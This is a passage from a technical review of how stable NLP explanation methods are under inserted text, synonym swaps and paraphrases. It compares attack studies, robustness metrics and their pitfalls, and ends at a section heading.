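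Inserting random words or unrelated Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only one or two points. Scores fell more when the inserted sentence resembled the task but left the right answer unchanged. For a positive review of a beer's appearance, that sentence might be "The tea looks horrible." For a question about where Super Bowl 50 took place, it was "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago."

The table gives scores before and after a sentence is inserted, averaged over insertions at the start and at the end. Scores are F1 for SQuAD and percent accuracy for the other tasks. The last column is for a VIB model also trained on human-marked rationales or, for SQuAD, on the sentences that contain the answer.

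| Task | Full-text BERT | VIB | SPECTRA | VIB with marked rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 | not tested |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 | not tested |

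Chen, He and colleagues summarize the losses when text is inserted as under 10 points in many cases for select-then-predict models, compared with 11 to 27 for full-text models. Their detailed results vary more. VIB and SPECTRA lost less than 10 points in six of their ten tests, but about 20 on SQuAD and 35 to 43 on the hotel reviews. Full-text BERT lost between 7.7 and 34.3 points.

Comparing models by points lost also favors those that were less accurate to begin with. After the insertion, VIB and SPECTRA scored higher than full-text BERT in only five of the ten tests, and two of those leads, on MultiRC, were under one point. On SQuAD, SPECTRA lost fewer points than BERT but still scored 14 points below it. The select-then-predict models' clearest success was on the beer reviews, where both stayed near 90% while full-text BERT fell below the 68.9% it would have got by always choosing the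 more common class.

In the hotel task, which was to judge cleanliness, VIB's selector seems to have learned to pick out words about cleanliness whether or not they describe the hotel. An inserted sentence might be "My car is very filthy." When the adjective was "dirty" or "clean", VIB included it in the rationale 98.5% of the time, compared with about half the time for "old" or "new". On the beer reviews, it included "horrible" or "fabulous" from the sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

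VIB's score on SQuAD also depended on where the sentence was inserted. It fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the inserted sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. The selector had apparently learned where useful sentences tend to be, as well as what they contain.

Chen, He and colleagues broke down VIB's accuracy on FEVER by what the selector kept when the inserted sentence came first. Accuracy was 91.1% when the selector kept the human-marked evidence and dropped the inserted sentence, and 73.6% when it did the opposite. The selector kept the inserted sentence in 56% of cases, so it was not a reliable filter. VIB was still right 77.7% of the time when the selector kept neither the evidence nor the inserted sentence. Other sentences may have contained enough evidence, or the selector could have encoded the label in its choice of sentences.

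Training on human-marked rationales did not protect VIB against inserted text. Paranjape and colleagues had found that marked rationales for a quarter of the training texts brought accuracy close to that of a full-text model. In the table, marked rationales also raise accuracy on unaltered texts, but almost all of that advantage disappears after the insertion. On FEVER, the VIB model trained with marked rationales kept the inserted sentence in 88% of cases. This is probably because people mark sentences that closely match the claim, so the selector learns to pick matching sentences. The inserted sentences copy the claim's wording with a few words changed, so they match too.

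Chen, He and colleagues got better results by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and teaching the selector to drop them. On FEVER, this raised VIB's accuracy after the attack from 82.6% to 87.0%, almost its original level. VIB kept the marked evidence and dropped the inserted sentence in 65% of cases, up from 32%. The training helped against attack sentences written to resemble the claims, even though the Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the claims.

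### Inserted words and the explanation

These experiments mainly measured whether predictions survived. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, looked for insertions that change the rationale and leave the prediction alone. They searched for word sequences a that have this effect across a whole dataset:

$$\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D_z(z_{\text{adv}},z_x)-\beta\,D_y(\hat y_{\text{adv}},\hat y_x)\bigr].$$

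D_z measures how much the rationale changes, D_y measures how much the prediction changes, and β sets the penalty for changing the prediction. One version of the search was designed to push the selector away from the words it had chosen before. The other was designed to make the selector keep only the inserted words.

Zhang and colleagues ran 200 tests, one for each combination of five models, five datasets, two kinds of network (GRU and BERT), training with or without human-marked rationales, and two versions of the attack. The models were Lei and colleagues' design, VIB, SPECTRA and two newer variants, FR and DR. They counted predictions as broadly unchanged if accuracy moved by no more than five percentage points. They measured changes in the rationale only on texts whose prediction stayed the same, a restriction Chen and Ji did not use for FLAT.

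A comparison on SPECTRA and the beer reviews shows how different the two kinds of insertion are:

| Inserted text | Accuracy | Overlap of rationale with human markings | Inserted words in the rationale | Original rationale words still kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written sentences | 91.1% → 76.9% | 38.3 → 37.0 | 14.9% | 83.3% |
| Words found by the search | 91.7% → 91.1% | 38.6 → 26.9 | 51.1% | 58.5% |

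The hand-written sentences, like those of Chen, He and colleagues, often changed the prediction but had little effect on the rationale. The words found by the search often changed the rationale but rarely the prediction. SPECTRA's rationales lost about 40% of their original words while its accuracy barely changed, so a user who checked only accuracy would have missed the change.

The affected models often showed the same faults that can arise in training. For Lei and colleagues' design on beer reviews, 57.0% of the affected texts showed degeneration, in which the rationale moved to commas, full stops and other meaningless tokens. For DR on the same reviews, the rationale moved to words that weren't about appearance in 48.1% of the affected texts. These percentages leave out the unaffected texts, so they don't show how often the attack worked, but they suggest that ordinary accuracy can hide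 a tendency towards degeneration that only appears when the input changes.

BERT and human-marked rationales both improved the original rationales in many cases, but neither prevented the problem. Under attack, the models kept more meaningless words and dropped some of the human-marked ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the search gets more accurate gradients from models with better rationales. The search needs full access to a model's internals, but the words it found for one model also had a weaker effect on others.

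Training for robust predictions didn't make the explanations robust either. Zhang and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' design on altered texts for two datasets, film reviews and MultiRC. The rationales stayed about as easy to change, except in the GRU version on film reviews, where they became easier. This evidence covers only one design and two datasets. The altered training texts also came from an earlier project that had replaced words such as nouns, names and numbers, so they prepared the model for replaced words, while the test inserted new ones.

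### Why FLAT's explanations held up better

These results don't contradict Chen and Ji's, in which FLAT gave more consistent explanations than ordinary training in all 32 comparisons, because those comparisons used synonym swaps rather than insertions. A synonym should get the importance of the word it replaces, and FLAT's penalty encourages this. The model should ignore inserted words, but the penalty can't train it to do so because an inserted word replaces nothing. FLAT's global scores don't help either, since "horrible" has the same score whether it describes the beer or the tea.

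Chen, He and colleagues chose insertions because a selector can protect the predictor only by leaving text out. If an edit changes the evidence itself, the selector may pick the right words, but the predictor still has to classify them correctly.

The two sets of experiments also compared different kinds of explanation. Chen and Ji compared rankings of words by importance, while the other experiments compared rationales, which can select only a limited amount of text. In the SPECTRA example with a budget of one word, suppose a fourth word with a score of 1.3 is inserted. The masks of the original three words change from 0.75, 0.25 and 0 to 0.53, 0.03 and 0, and the new word gets 0.43. The original words stay in the same order, so Kendall's tau between their old and new rankings is 1. But the second word has almost disappeared from the rationale, although its score hasn't changed.

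The training also differed, because FLAT's penalty acts on the mask scores, while the robust training that Zhang and colleagues tested rewarded only correct predictions. Chen and Ji had also found that such training often fails to make explanations more stable. Teaching a selector to drop Wikipedia sentences is closer to FLAT because it trains the selection directly. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this approach, so it isn't clear whether it would also protect the rationale from a deliberate search.

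The test of FLAT's explanations was also easier. The attacks on FLAT aimed to change the prediction, so any change in the explanation was a side effect, whereas Zhang and colleagues searched for ways to change the explanation itself. A similar search using synonym swaps might therefore change FLAT's explanations more than Chen and Ji's results suggest.

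## Synonym swaps that change the explanation but not the prediction

An attack on an explanation looks for a rewording that keeps the predicted class but changes the word importances as much as possible. Zhang and colleagues attacked select-then-predict models this way by inserting words. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, attacked ordinary classifiers with synonym swaps. They define the attribution robustness of an explanation as

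$$r(s)=1-\max_{\tilde s}\;d\bigl[A(\tilde s),A(s)\bigr],$$

where A(s) is the list of word importances for the text s, and the maximum runs over similar texts s̃ with the same predicted class. The distance d depends on the Pearson correlation between the two lists, which is 1 when the importances rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. It equals half of one minus the correlation. If the worst rewording brings the correlation down to 0.18, the distance is 0.41 and the robustness is 0.59.

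Nobody can try every rewording, so a search estimates the worst case. The search may miss the most damaging rewording. True robustness is therefore at most the search's estimate, provided the rewording it found means the same as the original.

The search first blanks out each word in turn and records how much the explanation changes. It then goes through the words from the largest change to the smallest. For each word, it tries up to 15 neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings that have the same part of speech. It keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted class, and stops after replacing a set share of the words.

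Ivankay and colleagues tested this search on five datasets: AG News, two sets of film reviews, Yelp ratings and a collection of real and fake news. The classifiers were a CNN, an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The explanations came from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention weights for the networks that had them. As a baseline, they replaced random words with random candidates that passed the same filters. The search lowered the correlation more than the baseline did for every dataset, classifier and explanation method.

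They also randomised the two choices separately. Visiting the words in random order weakened the attack only slightly, but picking replacements at random made it little better than the baseline. The attack's strength therefore depends mostly on which "synonym" the search picks.

### When "Rumsfeld" becomes "Clinton"

The paper's first example is a news item about Romania offering the US military an air base. The search replaces three of about 40 words, changing "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton", "location" to "places" and "Romania" to "Rumania". The classifier's confidence that this is world news falls only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the Integrated Gradients explanations before and after the swaps is −0.07.

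The two texts differ in meaning, since Donald Rumsfeld was the US defence secretary and "Clinton" is someone else. A classifier may have learned different things about the two names, and a faithful explanation would reflect that, so this result may not be a complete failure of the explanation. "Rumania" is a fairer test because it is only an old spelling of "Romania". The example doesn't show how far the correlation would have fallen without "Clinton".

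Other swaps are no better. Ivankay and colleagues list the words their search replaced most often and the usual replacement for each. On AG News, the most frequent is "Reuters", which usually becomes "Goldman". Business is one of the four AG News classes, so replacing a news agency with what looks like a bank ought to change the explanation. On IMDB, "movie" usually becomes "cinematographic" and "bad" becomes "wicked".

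They then applied these lists to new texts without querying the classifier, and the correlation still fell further than with random swaps. One possible reason is that many of the listed replacements change the meaning or make the sentence odd, which would affect any classifier and any explanation method.

They checked meaning with a sentence-embedding model, whose similarity scores mostly stayed above 0.7. This is weak protection, since antonyms can pass such a check about as easily as synonyms. In *Can We Really Trust Explanations?* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues instead had four postgraduates rate texts altered by a similar attack, from 1 (low similarity to the original) to 3 (high). Average ratings were 2.72 to 2.82 after one swap but only 2.12 to 2.41 after three, so results for a single swap are easier to trust.

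### How much does the search add?

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, attacked Integrated Gradients and LIME. Two of the five authors are Chen and Ji, who later proposed FLAT. They measured Spearman's correlation, which compares the positions of words in two rankings, and counted negative values as zero. These are their averages for Integrated Gradients on SST-2, for the altered text that changed the importances most and for one picked at random from the candidates:

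| Classifier | Under 10% of words swapped: worst | Random | 40–50% of words swapped: worst | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| BERT after adversarial training | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Integrated Gradients always gives the same explanation for the same text, so the correlation without any swaps would be 1. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the search lowered it by 0.35 with under a tenth of the words changed, and a random candidate lowered it by 0.20, so random swaps account for more than half of the drop. The random figure is also the better guide to the effect of edits not meant to mislead, although a careful editor would choose better synonyms than the program does.

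Sinha and colleagues included an adversarially trained BERT to find out whether the classifier or the explanation method was to blame for unstable explanations. Its explanations were less stable than DistilBERT's, and the gap was wider on AG News (0.38 against 0.81). But they didn't test the same BERT without adversarial training, so the difference could come from the architecture, and the comparison can't show whether a sturdier classifier helps or whether the method is at fault. Chen and Ji included that control in their FLAT experiments and found that ordinary adversarial training often failed to make explanations more stable.

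A synonym swap can also change the classifier's confidence a lot without changing the predicted class. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick". The classifier still predicts negative, but its confidence drops from 0.98 to 0.57. Integrated Gradients importances add up to the difference between the predictions for the text and for a blank baseline, so they have to change when the confidence does.

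Falling confidence can't explain all of the change in the explanations. RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 even with four words swapped, yet its explanations changed about as much as DistilBERT's.

### One swap, several scores

How unstable an explanation looks also depends on the measure. When Yang and colleagues attacked LIME explanations of a BERT classifier on SST-2 by swapping one word, 80% of the words changed rank. But the rankings before and after were still similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80, and on average 3.87 of the five most important words stayed in the top five.

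Exact matching of words exaggerates the change further. In the background section's example, "marvelous" replaced "fantastic" at the top of a list that continued with "heart" and "movie". The old and new lists share two of four distinct words, so their Jaccard index is 0.50. Burger corrects for this with partial credit for synonyms:

$$J_W=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}\mathrm{Syn}(a,a')}{|A\cup B|-m}.$$

A and B are the two lists, and a′ is the word now in a's place. Syn is 1 for an unchanged word and lower for a replaced one, and m is the number of replaced pairs. If "fantastic" and "marvelous" have a similarity of 0.9, the index becomes 2.9/3, or 0.97.

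The effect is larger for rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares the top word of each list, then the top two, the top three and so on. A setting p between 0 and 1 controls how much the top of the list counts, with lower values favouring it more. For the same swap and p = 0.5:

| Measure | Exact matching | With synonym weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| RBO | 0.29 | 0.93 |

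If the swap had replaced "movie", the third word, exact RBO would have been 0.92. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, warn that replacing one highly ranked word with a direct synonym can change a similarity score drastically. Their search therefore requires the new explanation to contain the original's most important words.

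Burger's published scores seem to leave out the −m in the formula. The patient's message from the background section scored 0.64, but the two lists had ten distinct words between them, so without the −m even perfect synonyms could have scored only 0.70. With it, the message would score about 0.91.

Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. They attacked LIME explanations of a DistilBERT classifier with nine different measures and counted an attack as successful once the similarity fell below a threshold. Burger later rescored the successful attacks with synonym weighting. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, report the two sets of results together. This is how often the attacks succeeded on patients' descriptions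 of their symptoms, with a threshold of 50%:

| Measure | Exact matching | With synonym weighting |
|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" (positions holding different words) | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule (places each word moved) | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 8% | 0% |

With exact matching, LIME looks very unstable by three of these measures and fairly stable by the others. A Jaccard index that weights words by their LIME importance gave a success rate of only 2%.

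The large drops in the last column are less impressive than they look. For the Jaccard index, weighting raised the average similarity after a successful attack only from 0.47 to 0.57. That lifted most texts back over the 50% threshold because the search had stopped as soon as the exact score fell below it. A search guided by the weighted score would have kept swapping words, and might have succeeded far more often than 8% of the time.

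Synonym weighting also gives credit for bad swaps, because Burger took the similarities from GloVe embeddings, which place antonyms close together and probably names such as "Rumsfeld" and "Clinton" too. Nor does the weighting fix a measure that ignores how the words are ranked. In a tweet about dogs from the 2024 experiments, replacing "play" with "toy" in "while i play tennis" moved "tennis" from seventh place to first and raised its LIME weight from 0.04 to 3.04. The two lists contain the same eight words except for the swap, so the weighted Jaccard index would be above 0.9 even if "toy" earned only half credit. RBO with p = 0.5 gave 0.289, which reflects the change better.

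### Changes that happen without any rewording

Explanations change somewhat even when the text stays the same. Researchers need to subtract this baseline variation from any measured effect before attributing the rest to rewording.

LIME's explanations vary between runs on the same text because it relies on random copies of that text. According to Burger and colleagues, a similarity of around 70% is close to what repeated runs produce for some datasets or unusual sampling settings. An attack that lowers similarity to 60% may therefore have changed the explanation much less than it appears to. Sinha and colleagues used 500 copies, which leaves about three times as much sampling error as 5,000 would. They don't report a repeated run on unaltered text, so it is unclear how much of their LIME result is noise.

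Running LIME twice on the original text doesn't show how low a search could push the similarity score by chance. Suppose repeated runs have an average similarity of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A search that tries 50 replacements and keeps the lowest score would reach about 0.64 even if none of the replacements had any effect. A fairer test would explain the chosen text again with new random copies and report that score.

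Retraining gives a second baseline for how much explanations vary when the text stays the same. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 transformer classifiers on each dataset, changing only the random seed. They kept the classifiers with equivalent accuracy and the texts on which all of those classifiers agreed. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, a deterministic method that passes each prediction back through the network. For each text, they correlated each classifier's explanation with the average of the others.

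In their simplest task, the two classes of sentences differed only in whether they contained "John" or "James". The explanations agreed almost perfectly. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. On real texts, agreement also differed between sorting scientific abstracts by field and separating news reports from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suspect this is because the two scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies.

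A correlation of 0.7 with an average overstates the agreement between two individual classifiers, because averaging removes much of the noise. If each explanation is a shared pattern plus independent noise, the correlation between two of them is 0.7 squared, or about 0.5.

This floor doesn't apply to an attack the way LIME's does, because the attacked classifier stays the same. But it matters to anyone who wants to learn about the task from an explanation. If a word's importance depends on the random seed, it describes one particular classifier and may not help much in understanding what makes a text positive or negative.

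### Is the explanation wrong, or has the reasoning changed?

Ivankay and colleagues conclude from their attacks that the explanations are unfaithful. They assume, as described in the background section, that similar decisions on similar inputs imply similar reasoning. Yang and colleagues also treat changed explanations as a weakness of the explanation method.

Jacovi and Goldberg, whom Ivankay and colleagues cite for the assumption, say only that other researchers rely on it, and leave its validity to later work. They also consider it unproductive to keep disproving explanation methods with counterexamples, because every explanation simplifies the classifier and will therefore diverge from it on some text. They would rather know for which tasks and texts an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

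Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, reject the inference that an explanation is unfaithful if it changes while the prediction stays the same. The classifier's reasoning may have changed, as with Chen and Ji's model B, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. The predicted class reveals little about that reasoning, since with two classes even a classifier that reasoned at random would give the same answer half the time.

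To observe the model's reasoning without using the explanation methods in dispute, they trained a select-then-predict model on SST-2. Its selector passes about 20% of the words to the predictor, so a change in the selected words means the predictor used different evidence. They then searched for synonym swaps that changed the selection as much as possible without changing the predicted class. When comparing selections, they counted a word and its synonym as the same word. With 10% of the words swapped, the old and new selections overlapped with an average F1 score of 0.32, and in 31.8% of the texts they had no word in common. With 20% swapped, these figures were 0.18 and 50.5%.

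For comparison, two random selections of four words from a 19-word sentence would have an average F1 score of 0.21 and would share no words about 35% of the time. So by swapping a tenth of the words, the search could often make the predictor use almost unrelated evidence for the same answer.

An ordinary BERT may not change its reasoning as easily. A selector can keep only a fixed number of words, so a tiny change in its scores can make it select "wonderful" instead of "superb". A classifier that reads the full text could keep using both words. Also, the swaps came from TextFooler, so some of them probably changed the meaning.

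The explanation method also matters. When Yang and colleagues attacked the same BERT with one swap per text, the average Spearman correlation was 0.80 for LIME, 0.71 for Integrated Gradients and 0.48 for plain gradients. A change in the classifier's reasoning can't easily explain such different results, although the attack differed for each method. LIME's higher score doesn't make it more faithful, since a method that ranked words by their length would be very stable even though its rankings had nothing to do with the classifier.

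The same six people wrote *Logic Traps* and Yang's paper. The latter, which came a year later, ranks explanation methods by how well they withstand synonym swaps but doesn't mention the objection raised in *Logic Traps*.

### What this means for learned masks

The attack studies by Ivankay, Sinha and Yang tested gradients, attention, LIME and the removal of single words, but no learned masks. Only Ju's experiment tested one, and it shows that a selector that reads the whole text can be just as easy to disturb. L2X and GMASK also compute their masks from the whole text, so a swap can change the scores of words that stayed the same. Ivankay's search requires only the explanations and the classifier's outputs, so the same search could attack these masks.

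VMASK and FLAT instead give each word a fixed score, so if a search swaps two words in a 20-word review, the other 18 scores can't change. The most the search can do is find replacements with very different scores from the originals, which FLAT's penalty is meant to prevent. Global scores would therefore look stable in these tests, but partly because they can't reflect a change in which words the classifier relies on. If the swap made the classifier rely on "movie" instead of "marvelous", neither word's score would change.

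The classifier used with the mask can still be unstable, and none of these studies searched for synonym swaps that change its Integrated Gradients or LIME explanations without changing its predictions.

### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether the classifier or the explanation changed, one can test each explanation against the classifier's behaviour on its own wording. Suppose an explanation ranks "fantastic" first in a review, but ranks "movie" first after "marvelous" replaces "fantastic". The next step is to remove words from the reworded review and record the probability of "positive". These invented figures show what each side of the dispute would predict:

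| Word removed from the reworded review | If the reasoning changed | If the explanation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "marvelous" | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| "movie" | 0.55 | 0.88 |

In the first case, the classifier does depend on "movie" after the swap, and the new explanation is right. In the second, it still depends on the word of praise, so the old ranking, with "marvelous" in place of "fantastic", would explain the prediction better than the new one. To estimate how often each case occurs, one could compare how well the old and new rankings predict the effect of removing words across many texts. The test would need original and swapped texts that people had judged equivalent and that the classifier labeled with similar confidence.

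The experiment's weak point is how it removes words. Ju and colleagues argue that removing words is itself an explanation method, and that the test favours whichever method resembles it most. When they deleted words from SST-2 reviews, the method that scores each word by deleting it had the highest AOPC of three methods, at 0.541 against 0.477 for the runner-up. When they replaced the words with BERT's suggestions, the runner-up, which also uses such suggestions, came first with 0.391 against 0.378. The experiment would therefore have to use several kinds of removal and count only the texts on which they agree.

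A task with only one possible clue would avoid the problem. In Loncour and colleagues' sentences about John and James, an accurate classifier has to rely on the name. If replacing another word with a synonym made the explanation rank the synonym above the name, the explanation would almost certainly be at fault. Passing this test would be only a minimum requirement, because film reviews offer a classifier many clues to switch between.

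## Paraphrasing whole sentences

Paraphrases are harder to test than synonym swaps because the old words may have no clear counterparts in the new text. "The ending ruined the film" might become "The film was ruined by the ending", which reorders the words and adds two. It might also become "It all falls apart in the last ten minutes", which keeps only "the". Kendall's tau and top-k intersection both require corresponding words, and the second paraphrase has almost none.

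Yang and colleagues left paraphrases out of their 2022 stability tests because, as they explain in a footnote, paraphrasing attacks change too many parts of the input at once to suit methods that score individual words. One of their measures counts the positions where the word's rank has changed, which makes little sense if the two texts differ in length.

### Matching the words up

One option is to have a program link the corresponding words before comparing their importance. Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023) name two main difficulties with this linking in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment*: some words have no counterpart, and others correspond to several words. In one of their datasets, 63.8% of words had no counterpart. Each pair in that dataset has one sentence that entails the other, so the two sentences probably differ more than paraphrases do.

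Their method gives every word a weight and looks for the way to move the weight of one sentence onto the other over the least total distance, where words with similar embeddings are close together. The standard version has to match every word. A relaxed version can leave some weight unmoved, which suits words like "by" that appear in only one wording. But an explanation can give such a word a lot of importance, and a comparison of matched words would then miss it.

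Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used alignment to compare explanations of English sentence pairs with explanations of their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. When several translated words matched one English word, they added up the scores, so "8pm" was compared with the total for "20" and "Uhr". The average Spearman correlation ranged from almost 0 to 0.72, depending on the explanation method. For Integrated Gradients, the average correlation was 0.19 when they averaged the numbers in a word's embedding and 0.61 when they took the length of the vector, which ignores whether a word counts for or against the prediction.

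A high correlation across wordings isn't enough to show that an explanation is faithful, though Zaman and Belinkov treat it as a sign of faithfulness. Layer activation reached 0.70, yet it measures how strongly a layer responds to each word, regardless of the predicted class.

Adding up scores also suits Integrated Gradients, whose importances add up to a meaningful total, better than VMASK, whose mask values are probabilities that stay near 0.5 for unhelpful words. Suppose "dull" has a score of 0.90 and the words of its paraphrase, "a waste of time", have scores of 0.50, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.50. Adding the scores gives the phrase 2.35, averaging them gives 0.59 and taking the highest gives 0.85. Only the highest looks reasonable here, and no rule is obviously right in general.

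Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, tested active and passive versions of sentences on Phi-3 Medium, a generative language model. They aligned the corresponding tokens and reported a Spearman correlation of 0.91 for their method, compared with 0.54 to 0.72 for reduced versions of it. HETA multiplies each token's score by a weight, and two of the reduced versions either drop the weights or make them all equal. By the published formula, these two should rank the tokens identically, but their correlations were 0.68 and 0.61, which suggests caution about smaller differences.

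### Comparing without matching

Another option is to compare the meanings of the selected words. If one explanation picks "bored" and the other picks "held" and "attention", one could compare the average embeddings of the two selections. This needs no alignment, but it has the same problem as synonym weighting because embeddings place many antonyms close together. The result also depends on whether the explanation picks small words such as "never", without which "held" and "attention" suggest praise.

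One can also reduce each explanation to a single number, such as its AOPC, and compare the numbers. This comparison is always possible, and a difference can show that something changed. Equal scores don't show that the explanation stayed the same, because two explanations can have the same AOPC and no words in common.

### What a fall in ESS means

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, use a summary score for a whole collection of texts. They explain sentiment classifiers with SHAP, a close relative of SampleShapley. Their Explanation Stability Score (ESS) is the average cosine similarity between the explanations of two texts with the same label:

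$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\bigl(S(x_1^{(i)}),\,S(x_2^{(i)})\bigr).$$

S(x) is the list of SHAP importances for the text x, and N is the number of pairs. Sakib and colleagues computed the score for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on samples from SST-2 and IMDB, before and after rewording the texts. For BERT on the SST-2 test set, the score fell 14%, from 0.1097 to 0.0945.

The study produced its "paraphrases" by replacing words with WordNet synonyms at a probability of 20%. The sentences kept their structure, so this is another synonym experiment.

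ESS also never compares a text with its reworded version. Suppose two positive reviews of two words each have the explanations (1, 0) and (1, 0), which gives an ESS of 1. If rewording moves all the importance to the second word in both, the explanations become (0, 1) and (0, 1), and the ESS is still 1 even though each explanation has changed completely. A score of 0.11 is not a sign of instability either, because two positive reviews mostly contain different words and should have different explanations. The formula multiplies the two explanations position by position, so it compares the fifth word of one review with the fifth word of another unless the explanations follow the order of a vocabulary.

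A t-test on 200 samples gave t = 2.32 and p = 0.021 for the fall of 0.0152. That implies a standard error of about 0.0066, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.028. Even this range may be too narrow, because each review belongs to many pairs and the similarities aren't independent. But the score fell in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and split, which would rarely happen by chance, although the three models probably received the same altered texts.

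The fall in similarity is probably real, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier's reasoning changed. SHAP's sampling error affects the original and reworded texts alike, so it gives no particular reason to expect a fall. Rare synonyms could cause one, because BERT splits many of them into several tokens, which shifts every later token to a new position. That shift alone could lower a similarity score computed position by position.

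Sakib and colleagues also conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust than those of the larger models, but its score on the SST-2 test set fell by 23%, the largest relative fall of the 12. The absolute fall was small, from 0.0061 to 0.0047, but a score so close to zero has very little room to drop.

A baseline for ordinary variation would have helped, like the one in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). This study traces the internal connections that language models use to rate texts, then repeats the tracing after rewording the rating instruction. For Qwen2.5-7B on an inference task, the 200 strongest connections under each wording had a Jaccard index of 74.9%, so the two sets shared about 171. When the wording stayed the same, the strongest connections from two halves of the data had an index of only 65% to 70%. Rewording the instruction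 therefore changed the strongest connections no more than using different examples did.

### Paraphrased conversations

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, tested real paraphrases, and partly avoided the alignment problem by scoring whole turns of a conversation as well as words. Their model, MTAG-Probe, reads conversations in which a chatbot behaved unsafely and marks the user turns, and the spans of text within them, that contributed to this. They paraphrased each user turn separately and kept the turns in order, so every turn still had its partner even where the words didn't. F1 measures agreement with the labelled evidence:

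| Unit | F1 before | F1 after | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 61.9 | 46.9 | −15.0 (−21.5 to −8.9) |
| Spans | 91.4 | 88.0 | −3.4 (−6.7 to 0.0) |

The fall for turns is too large to attribute to the choice of test conversations. Paraphrasing also changed the order of the turn scores, so the fall isn't only due to scores dropping below the cutoff for marking a turn. The Spearman correlation between the scores before and after paraphrasing was only 0.419.

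Some of the fall could come from the labels. Subramanian and colleagues created them by replacing parts of a conversation with neutral text and checking whether the chatbot's behaviour became safer. The labels therefore describe the effect of the original wording. If a paraphrased request would have influenced the chatbot less, MTAG-Probe was right to stop marking it.

Subramanian and colleagues interpret the small fall for spans as a sign that finding the evidence within a turn is fairly robust. But in a related group of their test conversations, the labels marked 82.4% of the scored characters as evidence. If the share was similar here, a program that marked every character would get an F1 of about 90, so F1 could hardly detect a change in which words the model selected.

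MTAG-Probe resembles a selector that reads the whole text, but it isn't a mask, because its scores don't multiply a classifier's input. Its turn scores show how much the output of a trained network of this kind can change when people would say the meaning hasn't changed.

### One sentence in two word orders

Two kinds of mask can behave differently when "The ending ruined the film" is changed from active to passive. The vocabulary mask works like the one in Chen and Ji's VMASK, so moving a word can't change its score.

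The other mask comes from an invented selector that reads context. It starts from the same logits (0 for "the", "was" and "by", 0.1 for "film", 0.2 for "ending" and 2.5 for "ruined"), then adds half the total of the original logits of up to three preceding words. The logistic function turns the results into scores:

| Word | Vocabulary mask, both versions | Context mask, active | Context mask, passive |
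|---|---|---|---|
| "ruined" | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| "film" | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| "ending" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| "the" before "film" | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| "the" before "ending" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| "was" | 0.50 | absent | 0.51 |
| "by" | 0.50 | absent | 0.79 |

With the vocabulary mask, the shared words keep the same scores, and only "was" and "by" are new. (A verb like "steal" would also change form, from "stole" to "stolen", and the two forms have separate scores.) With the context mask, the second most important word changes from "film" to "ending", although both sentences make the same complaint.

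The example also shows how much alignment can matter. Kendall's tau between the two context masks, calculated over the five shared words, is 0.2 if each "the" is paired with the "the" before the same noun and 0.4 if they are paired in order of appearance. Both calculations leave out "by", which has a score of 0.79.

### Stability by construction

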